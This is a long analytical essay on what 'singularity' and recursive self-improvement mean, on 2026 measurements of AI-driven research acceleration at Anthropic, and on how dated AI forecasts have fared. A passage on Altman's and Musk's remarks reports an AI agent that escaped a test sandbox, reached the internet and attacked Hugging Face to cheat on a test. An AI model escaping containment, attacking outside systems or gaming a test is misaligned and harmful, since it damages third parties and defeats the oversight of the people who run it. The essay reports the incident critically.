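These models answer much of Marcus's complaint that nobody announcing the Singularity has defined it. Cunningham and colleagues are more definite than Good, Vinge and Bostrom were. They name an event, self-sustaining acceleration, and a quantity with a clear unit, algorithmic efficiency. They also describe an observation that would count for or against the event. A company could measure the extra research from each ECI point and compare the result with a threshold, and others could check its work.

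But this event need not produce machines far more intelligent than people. Self-sustaining acceleration can start before AI reaches human level, and can end soon afterwards. Suppose two processes in training a model each use half the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI eliminates the computing power that process needs, overall efficiency only doubles. Cunningham and colleagues expect such "growth spurts", particularly where a computer can check the results with little computation.

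The scale matters again when the claim is about capability itself. Suppose a model scores 150 on the ECI, and its successors gain 10 points in the first year, 10.5 in the second and 11 in the third. Cunningham and colleagues define capability as e raised to the power of the ECI, so its growth rate is rising and progress is accelerating. As a percentage of the score, however, growth falls from 6.7 to 6.6 to 6.5 per cent. Their definition is better because the zero of the index is arbitrary, as on the Celsius scale. But they still have to assume that a point represents the same amount of progress at every level, and no calculation about the loop can justify that assumption.

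A single number may also combine abilities that should be separated. Cunningham and colleagues therefore distinguish "narrow" capability, which helps to improve algorithms, from "broad" capability, which produces economic value. Only narrow capability has to be in the feedback loop. Efficiency and narrow capability could accelerate together while broad capability hardly changed, perhaps because practical work needs data that better algorithms don't provide. For broad capability to accelerate too, efficiency gains must keep improving it, so Cunningham and colleagues add a term to their condition for whether this effect is strengthening or weakening.

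They think an acceleration in narrow capability is more likely in the near term. It might bring striking results in mathematics and software but slow progress in messier fields, though a narrow system could also discover something that helped with everything else, such as a way to learn from far fewer examples. Whether to call the narrow version an intelligence explosion depends on how much weight one gives to each kind of ability, and the measure of efficiency doesn't determine those weights. For practical purposes, Cunningham and colleagues suggest defining broad capability by its economic value. This provides a unit, but an AI that proved a famous theorem would then count as more capable only to the extent that somebody would pay for the proof.

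## 2001 to 2026: what counts as recursive self-improvement, and whether it has begun

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether progress would keep speeding up by itself, but most people who announce that AI has begun to improve itself mean something else, which they usually call recursive self-improvement (RSI). Eliezer Yudkowsky defined RSI in 2001 as a process in which a system improves its own capacity to improve.

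A chess program that adjusts how it values its pieces may play better, but it doesn't get better at adjusting itself, so its improvement is not recursive. A program that rewrites the part of itself that finds improvements may find the next one more easily. Yudkowsky had in mind a machine that edits its own code. In the laboratories of 2026, people use one model to help build another, so "self" has come to mean a family of models or AI in general, and it is easy to use the old term for a much weaker claim.

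AI companies don't share a definition of recursive self-improvement (RSI). According to Fortune's *As AI companies get closer to 'recursive self-improvement'* (2026), some count any feedback from AI into improving models, while others mean AI that improves models fully autonomously. Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026) describes RSI as a technique that lets a system autonomously design and develop its successor. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* adds that no human may intervene. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* is less strict and reserves "full" RSI for AI that can repeatedly help build more powerful successors with minimal human guidance.

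The table compares these meanings with Yudkowsky's and with self-sustaining acceleration.

| Meaning | How much may people do? | Must the ability to improve rise? | Must progress accelerate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky's definition of 2001 | Not specified | Yes | No |
| Any feedback from AI | Almost everything | No | No |
| AI designs its successor alone | Nothing | No | No |
| Repeated successors with minimal guidance (Axios) | A little | Probably | No |
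| Self-sustaining acceleration | Any amount, if it doesn't grow | Yes, in effect | Yes |

Yudkowsky's definition comes close to requiring acceleration, but a system can improve its capacity to improve and still slow down. If it gets 10 per cent better at finding improvements while the remaining ones get 20 per cent harder to find, its progress slows by about 8 per cent.

Full automation doesn't guarantee acceleration either. If a company replaced all its researchers with AI systems that did the same work at the same pace, its research would be fully automated but no faster. A successor system could also be much better at medicine and no better at designing AI. Conversely, people with very good tools could double their pace without any machine working alone. In a May review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) objected that Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility of substantial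 acceleration before full automation.

"Autonomous" is also ambiguous, since it can mean that people do none of the work or that nobody supervises it. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Jared Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight". This implies that RSI could also happen with oversight. Under the Indian Express wording it could not, at least if oversight includes the power to step in.

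### From a "gentle" singularity to "the moment"

In his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*, Sam Altman granted that AI tools which help researchers differ from a system that updates its own code autonomously, but called them "a larval version of recursive self-improvement". Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, summarises the essay as an argument that the transformation will unfold gradually, as each improvement in AI becomes routine.

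In July 2026, Altman said on the *Relentless* podcast that we are in the singularity and added, "This is the moment." The remark fits badly with the essay's account of a gradual transformation, which would have no obvious moment. It also doesn't identify anything that had to happen before he could say it.

Elon Musk had been making the same announcement since January. In one version, he said the reason was that AI is already superhuman at many things. That is true, but a computer was superhuman at chess in 1997, and Musk did not say how many such abilities would be enough. Demis Hassabis's phrase "foothills of the singularity" implies that the singularity itself is still to come, though presumably soon. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, prefers to talk about "the AI exponential". Taken literally, this is the most modest of the four phrases, because growth can be exponential without running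 away.

Altman and Musk spoke soon after an agent running on two OpenAI models had escaped from a "sandbox", a closed environment for testing software. The agent got onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to try to cheat on a test. Brian Jackson of Info-Tech Research Group told Quiroz-Gutierrez that this did not show the Singularity had arrived. He thought a machine would also have to set its own goals and sustain itself, whereas these models were pursuing a task people had given them, and OpenAI could still shut them down.

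Jackson's criteria are his own, and Good's explosion could happen without meeting them, because people could tell machines to design better machines. But Jackson was right to reject the attack as evidence, because it concerns whether people can keep AI systems under control and has little to do with whether those systems are building better ones.

Quiroz-Gutierrez contrasts Altman's picture with Ray Kurzweil's, which he describes as an unmistakable break after which nobody can predict progress. That description fits Vernor Vinge's view better than Kurzweil's, but the contrast does raise a problem for Altman. If the Singularity can begin while people are in charge and life seems normal, then ordinary life is no evidence against it, and any new capability can be taken as evidence for it. Nick Bostrom accepts the same difficulty when he doubts that anyone would notice the moment, but his doubt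 is also a reason to distrust anyone who announces the date.

### Eight times as much code

Measurements from inside the laboratories are more useful than the announcements. In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that the amount of code each engineer added to the company's shared codebase stayed roughly constant from 2021 to 2024. It began to rise in 2025, when Claude became able to run code instead of only suggesting it, and rose faster in 2026 as models worked alone for longer. By the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the new code, with engineers directing and reviewing it.

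Anthropic warned that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures lines of code, not their quality. The discussion of Kwa's *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x* raises a less obvious reason for caution. Suppose engineers spend half their time coding and half on other work, and every project needs the two in fixed proportions. Even if coding took no time, they could finish only twice as many projects, and so would write only twice as much code. Under these assumptions, an eightfold rise means that each project now uses more code than before.

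Engineers may be replacing careful thought with experiments that take little effort and work just as well, or they may be testing many more ideas and finding good ones about as often as before. Thomas Kwa thinks these figures make a research speed-up of more than twofold plausible, but he presents this as his own opinion and says that others at METR disagree.

Anthropic also asks each new model to speed up some training code. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic says Claude now writes more than 80 percent of its merged*, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. On Anthropic's hardest and vaguest coding tasks, Claude's success rate rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76 percent.

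These tests measure the models' research skill more directly than a count of lines does. They don't show that Anthropic's training became 52 times faster, because a test program may leave far more room for improvement than code that experts have already tuned.

### Who leads the research

Anthropic then estimated that in August 2026 Claude took part in more than 90 per cent of the company's AI R&D work and led 26 per cent, up from under 1 per cent in February. Fortune explains that Claude "leads" a task when it can complete most of it from a high-level instruction, under human supervision.

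Anthropic used ratings from its own models to get this figure. If those models overrate work that resembles their own, the figure is too high. The result also depends on how one divides research into tasks and weights them. For example, choosing which experiment to run may take an afternoon but matter more than the month of coding that follows.

Even if the 26 per cent is exact, it isn't enough to calculate the speed-up. If that share of the work took no time and people did the rest at their old pace, research would be only 1.35 times as fast. The true speed-up could be larger, because Claude also helps with most of the rest, or smaller, if Claude takes as long over its share as people did.

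The same announcement shows how far "human supervision" has moved from a person watching a machine. Infobae reports that Anthropic examined more than 30,000 research and engineering agents running at once on its internal platform. They had made over a billion decisions, of which automatic monitors blocked one in 47,000. Nobody could read them all, but people still supervise in the sense that they set the tasks, review results and can look into what the monitors flag. Someone who requires a human to approve each step would already call much of this work autonomous.

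### METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic

These figures describe AI's part in the work. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which METR published on 5 November, examines whether the work itself has accelerated. METR's staff examined the company's internal data from 12 August to 29 October. They had test scores for unreleased models, records of algorithmic efficiency and training compute, staff surveys, figures on spending on AI agents, and about 15 interviews. They had expected diminishing returns and the need for ever more computing power to make a large acceleration unlikely.

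METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

The main public evidence comes from the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The AECI includes some tests that outsiders can't use. Since October 2025, AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The data include three unreleased models that finished training between July and October 2026. METR repeated the analysis with other statistical methods, with other sets of tests and without some models, and nearly every version gave a result close to two.

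The index's arbitrary zero does not affect the ratio of two gains, but stretching the scale unevenly does. If scores went from 120 to 130 in one year and to 149 in the next, the ratio of the second gain to the first would be 1.9. Squaring the scores would raise the ratio to 2.1, and taking their logarithms would lower it to 1.7. Modest changes of scale therefore matter less here than the statistical uncertainty, though a more extreme change could produce almost any ratio.

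Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes a better objection, from Toby Ord. Anthropic's Mythos came from a much larger training run than its predecessors, and such runs usually bring a one-off jump in ability. If one allows for that jump, progress was only about 1.4 times as fast. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied that the test scores were not METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part of its reasoning that Anthropic had left in.

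The reply may be correct, but it relies on evidence that readers can't see. METR's full report is about 100 pages long. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from it, and removed most of what METR found most informative. METR says the public must therefore depend on METR's judgment far more than is ideal, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's are very unsure how to fit the evidence together.

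METR's choice of comparison also affects the result. Anthropic's acceleration looks smaller when compared with other companies' models than with its own past, perhaps because Anthropic had been behind and was catching up. METR lists an unusually slow start between 2023 and 2025 as a reason it may have overestimated the acceleration.

### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the cause. Hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration, but METR doubts that they explain why it has lasted.

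Anthropic removed most of the reasoning behind the 80 per cent. Part of what remains is about timing. The scores began to rise faster in October 2025, around when Claude became able to write code alone for hours. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because METR also thinks that other causes played a large part in late 2025. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures by April and linked it to reasoning models, which people had trained to work through a problem before answering. When Mythos exceeded Anthropic's earlier trend, the company credited human research. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Claude Mythos #3* that Anthropic had interviewed the people involved, who said they had made the advance without significant help from AI.

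That finding is about the advances that produced Mythos, which were made before anyone could use Mythos for research, so it does not rule out a large effect later in the year.

In informal polls, employees with access to the best internal model gave a much higher number, saying it made them about 12 times as productive. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA y ahora sus modelos* (2026) notes that METR treated the answers as very weak evidence, because people had put little effort into them and one person's gain is not the company's. Estimates also differ on how individual gains convert into faster progress overall. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Ryan Greenblatt guessed that AI progress would double if researchers worked about five times as fast, and understood a model by the AI Futures Project to require about eight times.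 By either estimate, a true twelvefold gain should have produced more than the doubling that METR found.

If METR's central figures are right, progress runs at twice the old rate and AI is responsible for 80 per cent of the increase. Without AI, progress would then run at 1.2 times the old rate, so AI makes it about 1.7 times as fast.

The difference between 2 and 1.7 matters because Anthropic had committed itself to a threshold, which Rodriguez describes as the point where AI speeds up research enough to make two years of progress in one. In August, according to Benzinga (2026), the company did not believe that its research was moving twice as fast as it would without AI. On METR's figures, this could still be true in October, even though the pace had doubled compared with the past. Using Anthropic's private numbers, METR got 1.97. Anthropic has since said, in a filing for its stock market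 listing, that it has crossed the threshold, based on its current pace and what it expects from its next models.

Few definitions in this field are as close to operational as this one, because its threshold comes with a number and a method. But the number falls well inside METR's interval, and it matters whether one compares the present with the past or with a hypothetical present without AI.

### Two measures that rank the models differently

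METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks, whose answers a computer can check. Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that such tasks are misleading. He cites data from inside OpenAI and Google on how people there use AI, and finds that the models handle much shorter tasks in messy real work than extrapolations from benchmarks imply. Between June and October 2026, the length of the real tasks that OpenAI's models could complete 80 per cent of the time grew far more slowly than extrapolated.

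METR thinks the index may also sometimes understate progress. Scores on mathematics tests have not accelerated much, although AI has begun to solve problems that defeated mathematicians for decades. Both criticisms could be right, because real work and mathematical research require different skills.

Kaplan's article concerns another possible measure, pretraining loss. Before developers teach a language model to answer questions or write programs, they train it to predict text. The loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had published his company's losses in November and suggested that laboratories use them to set common limits on progress. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that loss has remained useful while many benchmarks have become obsolete.

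But loss does not account for reinforcement learning, the later training stage in which a model practises tasks and developers reinforce its successes. *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, lists the figures that Kaplan used for four OpenAI models.

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
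| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

Between GPT-4o and o3, the loss hardly changed while the AECI score rose by 22 points. GPT-4.5 has the best loss of the four models but scores below both o1 and o3. The two columns measure different things and rank the models differently, so rescaling them could not make them agree. A feedback loop that worked mainly through reinforcement learning would hardly show up in the loss.

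Kaplan therefore wants to combine tests of finished models with other evidence, including direct tracking of how much AI speeds up R&D. This is sensible for policy, but it means "AI is improving twice as fast" is incomplete until somebody names the measure.

### Has it begun?

The same facts give different answers under three of the definitions.

| Definition | Answer in December 2026 |
|---|---|
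| Any AI contribution to better AI | Yes, and it began years ago |
| Full automation of AI R&D | No |
| Self-sustaining acceleration | Unproven |

Computer scientist John Thickstun of Cornell University told the Associated Press that people have for years used one generation of models to write code for the systems that create the next. If any contribution counts, a single useful line of code from a model would have been enough to show that RSI had begun, without Anthropic's 26 per cent or METR's report. This definition is clear and easy to apply, but it makes the start of RSI a minor event, and an intelligence explosion doesn't follow from it.

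Full automation is a much stricter standard, and nobody has met it. Axios reports that people still choose the research goals, validate the results and oversee the computing infrastructure. Staff at Anthropic told METR that AI speeds up R&D mainly by assisting them, although METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who said METR had concluded that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to training on its own.

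This definition also has a practical weakness. A company could have one person approve each new model and truthfully keep denying that it had reached RSI, even if its AI did everything else. A regulator who waited for full automation could miss the acceleration that METR warned about in May.

Self-sustaining acceleration is harder to judge, and METR's result does not prove it. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration, but compute was still growing, so nobody has seen how the loop behaves without that growth. A single doubling of the pace could also be a one-off gain. If AI made every researcher twice as productive and then got no better at helping, progress would double in speed and then stay at that speed.

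A second and third rise in the pace with the same chips and staff would distinguish the two cases. METR reports some evidence that growth rates have recently risen further. It also found no significant bottleneck likely to prevent further progress over the next 12 months, though it changed its mind about this several times and is not confident. The rough estimate by Cunningham and colleagues, 9 per cent a point against a threshold of 15, could not settle the question either. The loop has become strong enough to show up in a company's overall pace, but nobody has shown that it could keep accelerating by itself.

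Yudkowsky's own definition gives another result, which depends on what counts as the "system". People used older Claude models to help build newer ones, which are better at AI research. If the system is Claude together with Anthropic's staff, it has improved its capacity to improve. If the system has to be the machine alone, it has done so only to the extent that it could have done the work without people, which in 2026 it mostly could not.

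### Whether the term is marketing

Some critics suspect that companies talk this way because it pays. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* criticises Anthropic's warnings in general, but the argument applies to RSI because Anthropic cites the prospect of AI building its own successor as a reason for caution. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. Eleven days later, Amodei announced a delay of at least six weeks to the company's next large training run, and the shares rose about 7 per cent that morning. The blog concedes that it can't tell how much of the rise the announcement caused, because index funds had to buy the stock that day. Its main complaint is that nobody outside the company could check the original date or confirm the delay.

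Companies have a financial interest in recursive self-improvement. Anthropic published its June figures days after filing to go public. A start-up called Recursive Superintelligence has raised hundreds of millions of dollars, and Jeff Dean, formerly Google's chief scientist, has left to found another start-up, which will first use its automated research system to improve its own AI.

But a commercial motive doesn't make a measurement wrong, and the METR report is hard to explain as advertising. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, though companies give it access and free use of their models. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR judged Anthropic's public August report to have understated the acceleration. A company that only wanted to impress investors would have had no reason to understate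 it. Anthropic did have a different reason to do so, because it had planned to have stronger security and internal monitoring in place by the time it crossed its threshold.

So the incentives run in both directions, and the figures have to be judged by their method. The defence that the underlying changes are measured works for the claim that AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. It gives much less support to Altman's and Musk's announcements, since neither man tied the word "singularity" to a measurement. It is weakest where Anthropic removed the evidence. McCandlish defended the redactions by saying that details of what drives the speed-up are commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. He also promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis. Outsiders could check much more of METR's conclusion if that report included the score, completion date and training compute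 of each unreleased model.

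## 1960 to 2026: what became of the dated predictions

Altman could say that we are in the singularity without naming anything that would prove him wrong. A prediction with a date seems firmer because people can check it when the date arrives. Several of these dates have now passed, most recently Friday 13 November 2026. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) calculated in *Doomsday* that the human population would approach infinity on that day if it kept growing as it had for two thousand years.

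The table compares their forecast with the best-known ones about intelligent machines. Words in quotation marks are the forecasters' own.

| Forecast | Event | Date | What would count as success | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Von Foerster and colleagues, 1960 | Human population "will approach infinity" | 13 November 2026, give or take 5.5 years | Population counts that follow their formula | Wrong |
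| Good, 1965 | "An ultraintelligent machine will be built", more probably than not | By the end of the twentieth century | A machine far better than everyone at every intellectual activity | Did not happen |
| Vinge, 1993 | "The creation of greater than human intelligence" | 2005 to 2030 | Unclear, since any of four routes will do | Open |
| Yudkowsky, 1996 | "The numbers match" for computers and the brain | 2021 | Unclear | Withdrawn |
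| Kurzweil | "A computer will pass the Turing test" | By 2029 | A pass under agreed rules | Depends on the rules |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | The Singularity | 2045 | Unclear | Open |

Of the forecasts about machines, Good's has the clearest outcome. No machine in 2000 came close to surpassing everyone at everything, so the result doesn't depend on what he meant by "far" surpassing. But he said only that such a machine was more probable than not, and one miss can't show that he judged the odds badly, since events with a 60 per cent chance of happening should fail to happen four times in ten.

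### Counting people

Biologists usually assume that a population grows more slowly as it gets crowded. Von Foerster and colleagues thought people might be an exception. People communicate and can join forces against nature, so a larger population may be better at keeping its members alive. They therefore let the percentage growth rate rise with the number of people, N, which leads to:

N = K/(t₀ − t)ᵏ

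Here t is the date and t₀ is the date at which the formula makes the population infinite. They fitted the formula to 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958. The best fit gave K = 179 billion, k = 0.99 and t₀ = 2026.87, plus or minus 5.5 years. Because k is so close to 1, the curve is nearly the hyperbola that the growth equation gives when r is 2, and each doubling takes about half the time that remains before t₀.

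The formula fitted the data well, with a typical error of about 7 per cent. "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" calculates that Charlemagne could have predicted the date to within 300 years from the evidence of his day, and Napoleon to within 30. The formula fails when extended far into the past, since it puts the first human being about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed.

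The formula gives a population for every year, so it could be tested before 2026. For the start of 1975 it gives 3.6 billion people, compared with an actual population of about 4 billion. IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026) reports that the formula did better than many demographers' projections in the 1970s and 1980s, and that the actual population fell below the formula's figures around 1993. For the start of 2026 the formula gives 205 billion, but the actual population is about 8.3 billion, according to TVOvermind's *Physicist Predicted In 1960 That Humanity Would Overwhelm Earth By 2026*. Moving the date of infinite population to 2032, the end of the margin of error, and keeping the other constants the same still gives about 33 billion for November 2026, roughly four times the actual population.

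The "if" in the forecast makes it true only in the trivial sense that a population following that curve would have gone to infinity. Von Foerster and colleagues also wrote that they could predict doomsday to within about ten years, and the population count shows they were wrong. They had recommended cutting the birth rate to about half, and according to IBTimes UK it is now slightly less than half its 1960 level.

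The blogger Scott Alexander's *1960* (2019) explains the failed forecast in terms of a technological feedback loop. In his account, more people produced more technology, which supported more people, until population growth slowed in the 1960s and broke the loop. He thinks AI might restore it, because money could then buy researchers directly. If he is right, two thousand years of well-fitting data gave no sign that one link in the loop was about to fail, which is a reason to be careful with the much shorter records of AI progress.

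### The clarity test

Unlike most of the other predictions, the population forecast passes what decision analysts call the "clarity test". A prediction passes if a clairvoyant who knew every future fact could say whether it came true without asking what the words meant. She could say at once whether the United Nations' estimate of world population for 2045 will exceed 9 billion. To say whether the Singularity will have happened by then, she would have to ask which event we mean, which quantity to look at, and how high it has to be. Someone who answers those questions after the date has passed can usually choose answers that make the forecast look right or wrong.

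Vinge tried to be careful about the date because an acquaintance had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had spent the previous thirty years promising results within thirty years. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* he said he would be surprised if "this event" came before 2005 or after 2030. One of his four routes to the event was a close enough partnership between people and computers. Later in the essay he remarks that someone with a PhD and a good workstation could probably already get top marks on any written intelligence test. By that standard the event had happened by 1993, at least twelve years before the earliest date he expected. Vinge plainly meant something more than this, but he didn't say how much more.

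The anonymous website Boys Who Cried AI lists the prediction as incorrect on its page *Vernor Vinge* because thirty years ran out in 2023. The site took the date from Vinge's abstract, which says that within thirty years we will have the "technological means" to create superhuman intelligence. Having the means to create something is different from having created it, and the body of the essay allows until 2030. A defender and a critic can therefore both quote Vinge accurately and still disagree about whether his prediction has already failed.

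Yudkowsky's date came from the same early essay as his series of ever shorter doublings. In a passage that the blogger Papworth reproduces, Yudkowsky tells the reader to combine current computing speeds, their doubling time and an estimate of the brain's processing power, and says that the numbers match in 2021. This could mean that computers would equal the brain in 2021 and the series would reach infinity four years later, or that the Singularity itself would come in 2021. On the first reading, whether the prediction succeeded also depends on which estimate of the brain's power one accepts. Vinge's essay mentions expert estimates that the computers of 1992 fell short of the brain by a factor of anywhere from a thousand to ten billion.

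In 2001 Yudkowsky guessed that a self-improving "seed AI" would go critical between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010. *Eliezer Yudkowsky*, from Boys Who Cried AI, notes that he later called predictions of this kind an error. He deserves some credit for admitting this, which too few people do.

Kurzweil's forecast that a machine will pass the Turing test by 2029 is more definite, but the test still needs rules. Turing set a time limit and a pass mark in his own forecast. He predicted in 1950 that, by about 2000, the average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of telling the machine from the person after five minutes of questioning. Nobody had built such a machine by 2000. Chatbots have since fooled most judges in short conversations, so Kurzweil may already be right if a few minutes are enough. He has a $20,000 bet on his prediction with the computing pioneer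 Mitchell Kapor, and a bet requires both sides to agree on what counts as winning.

### Ten times human or a thousand times

If a prediction sets no threshold, people who agree about the facts can still disagree by years about when it came true. Suppose that a machine reaches human level in 2029, that its ability can be measured on a scale with a true zero, and that this ability then doubles every year. It will reach ten times human level after 3.3 years and a thousand times after 10. A prediction of "far beyond human intelligence" by 2035 would be right if the phrase means ten times human level, but wrong if it means a thousand times.

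The choice of quantity makes the problem worse. Suppose a second respectable measure rises only with the square root of the first, as playing strength might with computing power. If the first doubles every year, the second doubles every two years.

| Threshold | Date on the first measure | Date on the second measure |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times human | 2032 | 2035 |
| 100 times human | 2035 | 2042 |
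| 1,000 times human | 2039 | 2049 |

The same history of a single machine gives dates seventeen years apart, and anyone who had predicted a year in between could find an interpretation that fit their prediction.

The vagueness of the threshold matters least for forecasts of a fast explosion. If ability doubles every month, it goes from ten times human to a thousand times human in less than seven months. The thresholds are also close together on curves that approach infinity at a finite date. The choice of threshold matters more if the transition is gradual, as Kurzweil expected and Altman described. Even a forecast of a fast explosion still needs a way to decide when the fast growth begins.

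### Ninety-five predictions, one date each

In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) tried to compare forecasts from a database of 257 predictions about AI since 1950, 95 of which included a date. The comparison was difficult because some forecasts gave ranges and others medians, and some concerned superintelligence while others concerned machines slightly below human level. Armstrong converted each dated forecast into a single year for "human-level AI". He used the midpoint of a range, rounded down. If a forecaster gave only a date for superintelligence or partial AI, he used that date unchanged.

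Under these rules, Vinge's range of 2005 to 2030 becomes 2017, a year he never named, for an event he defined differently. Armstrong and Sotala defended the treatment of partial AI and superintelligence by saying that the list had about as many predictions of one as of the other, and few of either. That may keep an average from being skewed, but it doesn't make the individual dates comparable. They also found that experts' predictions were often fifty years apart, and took this as strong evidence that experts were not predicting well. Some of each gap may exist only because the experts were predicting different events.

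They did see the problem of wording clearly, and their advice on it is still good. They suggested extracting a checkable version of each prediction. For instance, the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber had predicted an "Omega point" in 2040, and they said one must read his paper carefully to learn what counts as an Omega point and, more importantly, what doesn't. They denied that only checkable predictions have meaning, and they warned that the checkable version often says less than the original. For example, the philosopher J. R. Lucas had argued from a theorem in logic that AI is impossible, but the version they thought worth testing was that self-reference will cause trouble for advanced AI and programmers will have to deal with it.

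Their best-known finding was that experts and non-experts made much the same predictions. In both groups, over a third of the forecasts put AI between 16 and 25 years away, and 15 forecasts that had already failed showed a similar pattern. This distance is convenient for forecasters because it is soon enough to matter, but someone in mid-career would be near retirement or retired before the prediction could fail. The data did not support another popular theory, that forecasters expect AI just in time to save them from death. Only 12 of 55 predicted dates fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

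The comparison of experts with non-experts was mistaken. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published data had no column for expertise. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column recording how each prediction was made, including whether it relied on "expert authority". Kurzweil, Moravec and Good each appeared at least once in each group. Sotala (2016), under the same title, accepted the correction and pointed out that Grace could find the error only because the data were public.

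Armstrong then compared four groups properly, though with very little data. Of the predictions by people working on artificial general intelligence, 54 per cent put AI 10 to 25 years away. The figure was 47 per cent for futurists, 27 per cent for other AI researchers and 13 per cent for everyone else. So the groups do differ, and the most optimistic are those who chose to work on what they were predicting. The preference for a date about twenty years off is still present, but weaker than the original paper implied.

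A survey can avoid some of this by asking everyone the same question, but the answers depend on which question it is. In late 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. They asked some about "high-level machine intelligence", which exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast gave it a 50 per cent chance by 2047. They asked others about "full automation of labour", which arrives when machines could be built to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. The combined forecast gave that a 50 per cent chance by 2116.

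An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task ought to be able to do every occupation. Yet asking about occupations instead of tasks moved the forecast date by 69 years. Slow adoption by employers can't explain the gap, because both questions were about what would be feasible. The gap is also about five times as large as the change since the 2022 survey, when the forecast for high-level machine intelligence was 13 years later.

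Researchers may have pictured a list of tasks when answering one question and a surgeon or a judge when answering the other, and many people are better at imagining a machine that passes tests than one that does a job. The difference between their answers therefore doesn't show that they know nothing. But a headline that experts expect human-level AI by 2047 is incomplete without the definition of "human-level" they were given.

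### Scoring Kurzweil

Kurzweil's record should be easier to judge, because he has published well over a hundred dated predictions. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), he described life in 2009. After a blogger listed seven apparent failures, Kurzweil replied with his own tally, which IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* (2010) reproduces. Of 108 predictions, he counted 89 as entirely correct and 13 as "essentially correct", meaning they would come true within a few years. He admitted that one was just wrong and said it had been tongue in cheek.

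Armstrong (2013), in *Assessing Kurzweil*, asked volunteers to judge the same book on a five-point scale from true to false. A second group, recruited through the website Youtopia, did the same and was much harsher. Slashdot reports the results of a later exercise on the book's predictions for 2019. In *Futurist predictions*, the programmer Dan Luu checked another list, for which the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis had claimed 86 per cent accuracy, and put the figure at 7 per cent.

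| Judge | Predictions | True or roughly true |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 108, for 2009 | 94% |
| Nine volunteers | 172, for 2009 | 42% |
| Youtopia volunteers | 172, for 2009 | 30% |
| 34 volunteers | 105, for 2019 | 24% |
| Diamandis | 147, various dates | 86% |
| Luu | The list Diamandis cited | 7% |

Much of the spread comes from wording that judges can interpret differently. Kurzweil predicted that translation software would be "commonly used" on the phone by 2009, and defended this by citing apps that appeared at the end of that year. He also predicted displays built into glasses, and later said he had never claimed they would be common. In 2005 he told an audience that computers would disappear by 2010. IEEE Spectrum observes that this had already happened when he said it, if he meant only that small devices would take over some of computers' functions. Kurzweil replied to such criticism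 by asking reviewers to be fair and avoid "myopic interpretations" of his words, which is reasonable, though he reads them very literally himself when it helps him.

The judges disagreed on how many predictions the book made for 2009, with Kurzweil counting 108 and Armstrong 172. Dividing the text differently changes the score. For example, Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, though local roads would still be mostly conventional. One volunteer marked the first part false and the second true, so Kurzweil scored 50 per cent for a single wrong idea.

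Volunteers in the 2019 exercise, reported in *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019*, were told to use their intuition where Kurzweil's words were ambiguous. On the five-point scale, the standard deviation of their answers to a single prediction averaged about 1, and total disagreement would have given 2. They disagreed most about the prediction that computation would be "everywhere", so that a student's lack of a computer would be "rarely an issue". They agreed completely on five predictions, all of them false, including the prediction that phone calls would routinely include three-dimensional images projected through lenses.

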